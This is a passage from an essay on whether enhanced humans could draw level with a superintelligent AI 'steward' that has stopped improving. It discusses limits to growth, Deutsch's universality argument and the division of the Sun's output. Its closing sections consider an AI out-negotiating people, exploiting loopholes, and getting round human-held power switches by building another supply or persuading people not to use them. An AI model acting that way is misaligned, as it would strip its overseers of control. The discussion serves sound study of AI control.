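Training data could impose a much lower limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier": an AI that learns mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not invent new ones. They doubt that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. If so, each AI might level off near the human level, although a large group of them could still achieve far more than people. The recent results in mathematics show that AI can go beyond what people have proved, but they are weaker evidence that it can invent new concepts, because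 people had already stated the problems.

AIs can get new data from simulations and from acting in the world, but they also need a way to tell whether they have improved. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Programs and proofs are fairly easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether a new version of a steward gives wiser advice when nobody is wise enough to judge it. Without a reliable test, the steward's self-improvement might stall or make it worse.

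### When being cleverer stops helping

In some tasks, extra intelligence stops helping long before intelligence itself reaches a limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Beyond the range of a forecast, a superintelligence might predict rain little better than someone who knows the average rainfall for the month. It could still reduce the harm from floods it couldn't predict by building better defences.

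For other problems, the work needed grows too fast for computers to keep up. Finding the best setting for a row of switches by trying every combination takes twice as long with each extra switch, so a thousand times as much computing power allows only about ten more switches. A clever shortcut is often much faster, which is one reason to want more intelligence. However, Genewein and colleagues expect even a superintelligence to face some problems that it can't solve in practice. They also expect it to face some that no computer can solve in every case, such as deciding whether a given program will ever finish.

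Much research also has to wait for events in the physical world. Imagine a medical project that takes one year of thinking and nine years of trials. An AI that thinks a million times as fast would do the thinking in 32 seconds. Doubling its speed would save another 16 seconds, but the trials would still take nine years. A better thinker might choose a more promising treatment and need fewer trials, or replace some of them with simulations. But even a better thinker may need thirty years to confirm that a treatment prevents an illness for thirty years.

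On tasks like these, people could match a steward in practice while remaining far less intelligent. How large the remaining difference looks depends partly on the measure. If people get 99 per cent of diagnoses right and the steward gets 99.99, the gap is less than one percentage point, but people make a hundred times as many mistakes. Ord shows that as the share of correct answers approaches 100 per cent, the average time between failures can grow without limit.

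Intelligence keeps its value longer in contests, because winning depends on being better than the opponent. However strong two chess players become, each still needs to outplay the other to win. Bargaining and persuasion are similar. People might equal the steward at treating diseases and still lose every argument with it about when it should pause. However, a superintelligence can still lose a game if it starts with too great a handicap.

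Growth may also continue in abilities that people care little about. Chalmers noted that a runaway improvement in programming need not bring wisdom or happiness. He expected the ability to design AI to correlate more with the ability to design wise or happy minds than with being wise or happy. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve its algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The narrow ones could improve much faster because their results are easy to check, in which case humans might fall behind in chip design but in little else.

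### Why a growth curve doesn't show its own end

Suppose two AIs start with an intelligence level of 10, which at first doubles every year. One has no upper limit, while the other has a limit of one million, and its percentage growth falls in proportion as it gets closer. After ten years they stand at 10,240 and about 10,140, a difference of 1 per cent, which is probably too small for any intelligence test to detect. After twenty years, the first is above ten million and the second is at about 913,000.

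Measuring the return to research more accurately would not solve this problem, because the return could change at a higher level of ability. Thorstad's objection to relying on one point of the curve also applies to evidence of a slowdown. A few years of research getting harder might come just before an AI finds a better algorithm, or might begin a permanent plateau.

Fermi knew that his neutron count would not level off again because he understood uranium and had calculated how large the reactor needed to be. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody understands minds that well. A steward might come to understand its own mind well enough to predict where its growth would stop, but people would have trouble checking that prediction in advance.

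## If the AI levelled off, would humans end up level with it?

If the AI stops improving, humans who are still improving will gain on it. How close they get depends on where their own improvement stops.

In the shared example, the AI doubles every year and humans double every ten years. Now give each side a ceiling. Ord uses a standard equation for growth that levels off, in which K is the ceiling:

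dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small, the second term has little effect and growth is close to exponential. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first and growth stops. In the table, the AI's ceiling is 1,000, and the humans' ceiling is either 1,000 or 100.

| Year | AI | Humans, ceiling 1,000 | AI ÷ humans | Humans, ceiling 100 | AI ÷ humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
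| 10 | 912 | 2 | 456 | 2 | 460 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 31 | 32 | 24 | 41 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 506 | 2.0 | 91 | 11 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 970 | 1.03 | 99.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 999 | 1.001 | 100 | 10 |

Humans would eventually draw level with the AI if both had the same ceiling on ability, though they would reach it more than a century later. If their ceilings were different, the AI would permanently have ten times their ability.

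Once the AI has stopped improving, the time lag is a poor measure of the gap in ability. In year 200, humans are more than 180 years behind with either ceiling, but they are within a point of the AI with one and have a tenth of its ability with the other.

Like any such ratio, the figure of ten depends on the units. But changing the units can't make two minds equal if one stops at a level the other has passed.

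Whether humans would end up level with the AI depends on what stops each of them from improving. Ord leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. He suggests that a system might slow down because it is nearing some kind of perfection, or because its own size and complexity are holding it back. The first limit would be the same for both, but a brain would probably reach the second at a very different size from a data centre.

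The AI could even level off below the human limit. If a flaw in its original design held it at 1,000 while humans could reach 2,000, humans would pass it around year 110. However, an AI steward that knew how to raise people above its own level would presumably try the same methods on itself.

### Deutsch's argument that minds have the same range

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, has argued that humans and AIs can't have separate ceilings in any deep sense. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a short version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

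1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out the computations of any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. A human brain can therefore think anything an AI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can give humans as much speed and memory as the AI has.

The second step is standard computer science. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, though it may need extra storage and take several centuries to finish.

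The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch responds in book passages quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper already do. If they lack something else, part of the world must be impossible for them to explain, a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

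But an AI might have some special component that brains don't. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers a person born without the part of the brain responsible for love or mathematical insight. He argues that this part could only be another computer, which would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would give the person the missing ability.

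If this is right, an AI can still know more than people and think faster and more than they can, but it can't have thoughts that people could never have.

### Running a thought and understanding it

Commenters in the online discussion doubted that being able to carry out a computation means understanding it. One said that with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, they could follow every step of computing a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still have no idea what the result meant. Another compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions.

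A defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch's claim about explanation is separate from the claim about computation. That answers the objection but weakens the argument, because the theorem about universal computers then no longer shows that people can understand everything. As one commenter observed, people can't test whether they can understand everything by looking for an idea they can't think of.

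Brains are also much harder to program than laptops. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, but that installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons. He thought this would be highly immoral because it would create a person in a brain poorly suited to one. His example suggests that installing an AI's way of thinking in a human might also create a new person, in which case the original human would not have caught up with the AI.

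Gradual change might avoid this. One of the sceptical commenters accepted that a person could come to understand anything if new hardware joined the brain so slowly and smoothly that it became part of the mind. The enhanced person still couldn't explain everything to their earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain semiconductor mathematics to a kindergarten child.

Even minds with the same range may never reach the same level. Deutsch gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch thinks most differences in ability between people similarly come from knowledge, culture and interests. Patel was unconvinced and cited studies in which the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart correlated strongly, at about 0.8. He took this as evidence that brains themselves differ. Deutsch replied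 that the studies might have missed some other cause, such as adults treating similar-looking children in similar ways.

If Patel is right, people differ in hardware even though they are all universal in Deutsch's sense. A steward could offer everyone the same range if Deutsch is right, but many people would never use it.

### When speed decides

Deutsch once said that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. In a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on it. Deutsch agreed that a modern game needs a powerful graphics chip. The washing machine could in principle compute every frame of the game, but far too slowly for anyone to play it.

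An AI that had stopped improving could still think much faster than a person. If it thought a million times as fast, one hour of its thinking would take a person 114 years. A person with an ordinary brain wouldn't live long enough to work through an afternoon of its reasoning, even if every step was simple.

The writer and podcaster Sam Harris put a similar case to Deutsch in Harris (2016), *Surviving the Cosmos*. He imagined AIs that were no cleverer than people but a million times as fast, and calculated that they would do 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have to do one year of thinking, and could still take people along with them at that point. He also expected slower versions of the technology to come first, as brain add-ons that people could use too.

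Harris then asked what would happen if a superintelligent AI was easier to build than the add-ons, so that people needed its help to design them. In his scenario, this could leave people at the mercy of an AI with the wrong goals. If the AI is a good steward, however, the plan is to rely on its help. Once it has stopped improving, the add-ons can still bring people level with it, even if they arrive a century late.

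Häggström (2022), a mathematician who has written about the dangers of AI, objected in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* to Deutsch's conclusion that humans and AIs "will never be other than equal" in every important sense. In the discussion below his blog post, he joked that by the same argument he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since he too is a universal explainer. He had made the point seriously in a 2016 book, arguing that even if humans can eventually understand everything, they have many weaknesses now that an army of robots could exploit. Unequal military power would be an important kind of inequality.

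An anonymous reader objected that Deutsch never said robots couldn't wipe out humanity. This is true, and Deutsch told Harris that nothing guarantees civilization's survival. His argument is about what people can come to understand. But *The Beginning of Infinity* claims equality in every important sense, and Häggström's examples are enough to refute that. Häggström and Carlsen know the same chess rules, and either could find the best move with enough time, but Carlsen finds better moves before the clock runs out.

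Deutsch proposes adding whatever speed and memory people lack. Patel disputed that this would be easy, and adding enough to match the AI would leave the biological brain doing almost none of the thinking. That would probably not trouble Deutsch, who told Pinker, "I am a computer program," since a program loses nothing when it moves to a faster machine. People who see themselves this way may be able to reach the AI's level, but those who want to keep a living brain will have to accept a lower one.

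### Who gets the matter and energy?

A steward can share its knowledge with people and still have all of it, but if it gives them computers, it has fewer for itself. Deutsch's 2019 essay makes a similar point about an AI that wants to run a copy of itself, which must share its possessions with the copy, including the computers it runs on.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that superintelligence will finish developing its technology long before it finishes spreading through space. Once the technology was complete, nobody could invent a way to get more thinking out of a tonne of matter, so having only a small share of the matter would hold people back permanently.

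As a simple example, suppose that people and the steward divide the Sun's output, and that ability is proportional to energy. If the steward left people all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, each of eight billion people would have about 22 megawatts, around a million times the power a human brain uses. But the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and the steward would have the rest.

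| How they divide the Sun's output | All of humanity compared with the steward | One person compared with the steward |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 to 2.2 billion | 1 to 18 billion billion |
| People get 1 per cent | 1 to 99 | 1 to 790 billion |
| People get half | equal | 1 to 8 billion |
| Each person and the steward get the same | 8 billion to 1 | equal |

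Humanity as a whole can match the steward if it gets half the energy. For each person to match it, the steward could keep only about one part in eight billion of the energy, which would probably leave it unable to go on looking after everyone. A growing population would make this harder. Anyone who ran a copy of themselves would have to either split their share with the copy or ask for more.

The gap looks much smaller if ability depends on the number of tenfold increases in energy. A person's 22 megawatts is about six tenfold increases above the power of one brain, and the steward's supply is about 25. If half the Sun's output were divided equally among people, each person's share would be about 15 increases above one brain. If a mind could reach maximum intelligence with a few megawatts, the steward's extra energy would not make it any cleverer.

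Distance may also limit the size of a single mind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that a mind can avoid long delays by keeping its matter around one star. Signals between neighbouring stars usually take years, so a mind might gain little from expanding to a second star. In that case, anyone with a star of their own could be about as capable as any single mind the steward could build.

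Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, according to Ord, or about 25 for every person alive. Giving each person one star would use 4 per cent of a single galaxy, and billions of galaxies are within reach. The essay predicts that humanity will get only a tiny share of these stars, but even that could give everyone a mind of the greatest useful size. People would have to wait a long time, since most of the stars are thousands of light years away. The steward could still have far more minds than they did.

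Deutsch doubts that resources would matter this much. He told Harris it was almost inconceivable that a superintelligence would be short of atoms, because the universe has plenty. That may be true of an AI with a specific task, but minds that each want to be at least as large as the others can always use more atoms. The essay adds that even the reachable universe will eventually run down, and people with a small share of it would then have to live shorter lives or make do with smaller minds.

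People also disagree about how much an AI would give away. A commenter on the essay, repeating an argument of Yudkowsky's, compared leaving the Earth its sunlight to a billionaire giving a stranger a couple of dollars. The billionaire would barely notice the loss, but strangers don't usually get the money. Another commenter replied that people do spend something to protect endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

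To make humans its equals, the steward would have to give up far more of the Sun's output, either half or nearly all of it on the figures in the table. A third commenter doubted that an AI would settle for keeping people alive, because it would let them die out if it valued them slightly less and share real power with them if it valued them slightly more. A steward that cares about humanity should value people more than enough to share power, but it might still think there were better uses for half the Sun's output than making people its equals.

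### Levels that stay where they are

People could match the steward at some tasks without having equal resources. In 2007, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer solved draughts by showing that perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw. Someone with a perfect strategy stored in an implant could draw every game against the steward, even if it had a billion times their computing power.

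Reliability also has a maximum, 100 per cent. An enhanced surgeon who never made a mistake would be as reliable as a steward that never made one. The steward might still be able to do harder operations, or the same ones with less effort.

Some larger goals also require only a fixed level of ability. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing researchers to work out how to build a superintelligence that is reliably good for people. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold and had no way of telling that they weren't. Enhanced researchers would need judgement good enough that when they expected an idea to work, it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be enough.

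The same two writers gave a flat "No" when asked whether enhancement could keep humans level with AI. Both views are consistent because the ability needed to solve this problem doesn't rise each time an AI improves. The researchers wouldn't have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger, and people only slightly cleverer than today's would probably keep ordinary human motives.

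But humans could still face a deadline if someone else's AI kept growing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers might need decades, and they want governments to shut down the AI companies first. They don't expect enhanced humans to win a six-year race. People under a steward that had levelled off could take as long as they needed.

Those people would have fixed goals of their own, such as understanding an agreement with the steward. Suppose it offers them a tenth of the Sun's output for a thousand years. The text doesn't get harder to understand as the steward gets cleverer, so once people could understand it, they would not have to keep improving.

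Negotiating the offer is different, because it depends on the two sides' relative ability. The steward might know exactly how little people would accept, while they had no idea how much it was willing to give. It might also find loopholes they had missed. People could reduce that danger by insisting on short agreements with terms they could easily check. For example, they could check a promise never to build anything on Mars by observing the planet.

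Self-defence depends even more on relative strength. Suppose the ability scores work like the strengths behind chess ratings, so that their ratio gives the odds of winning. If the AI's ceiling were 1,000 and the humans' were 100, humans would win one contest in eleven. With a shared ceiling, they would eventually win about half. They still wouldn't be very secure if a single defeat were final, because they would have only a 3 per cent chance of winning five contests in a row.

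People who can't match the steward's strength could ask for a better starting position. An agreement might give them sole control of the power switches for most of the steward's computers. If this multiplied their odds of winning a contest by twenty, people with a tenth of the steward's strength would win two out of three. They would still have to stop the steward from building another power supply or persuading them not to use the switches.

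If the steward had levelled off, an advantage of that size could protect people for as long as the agreement lasted. If the steward's strength was still doubling every year while people's stayed the same, the advantage would also have to double every year to keep protecting them.
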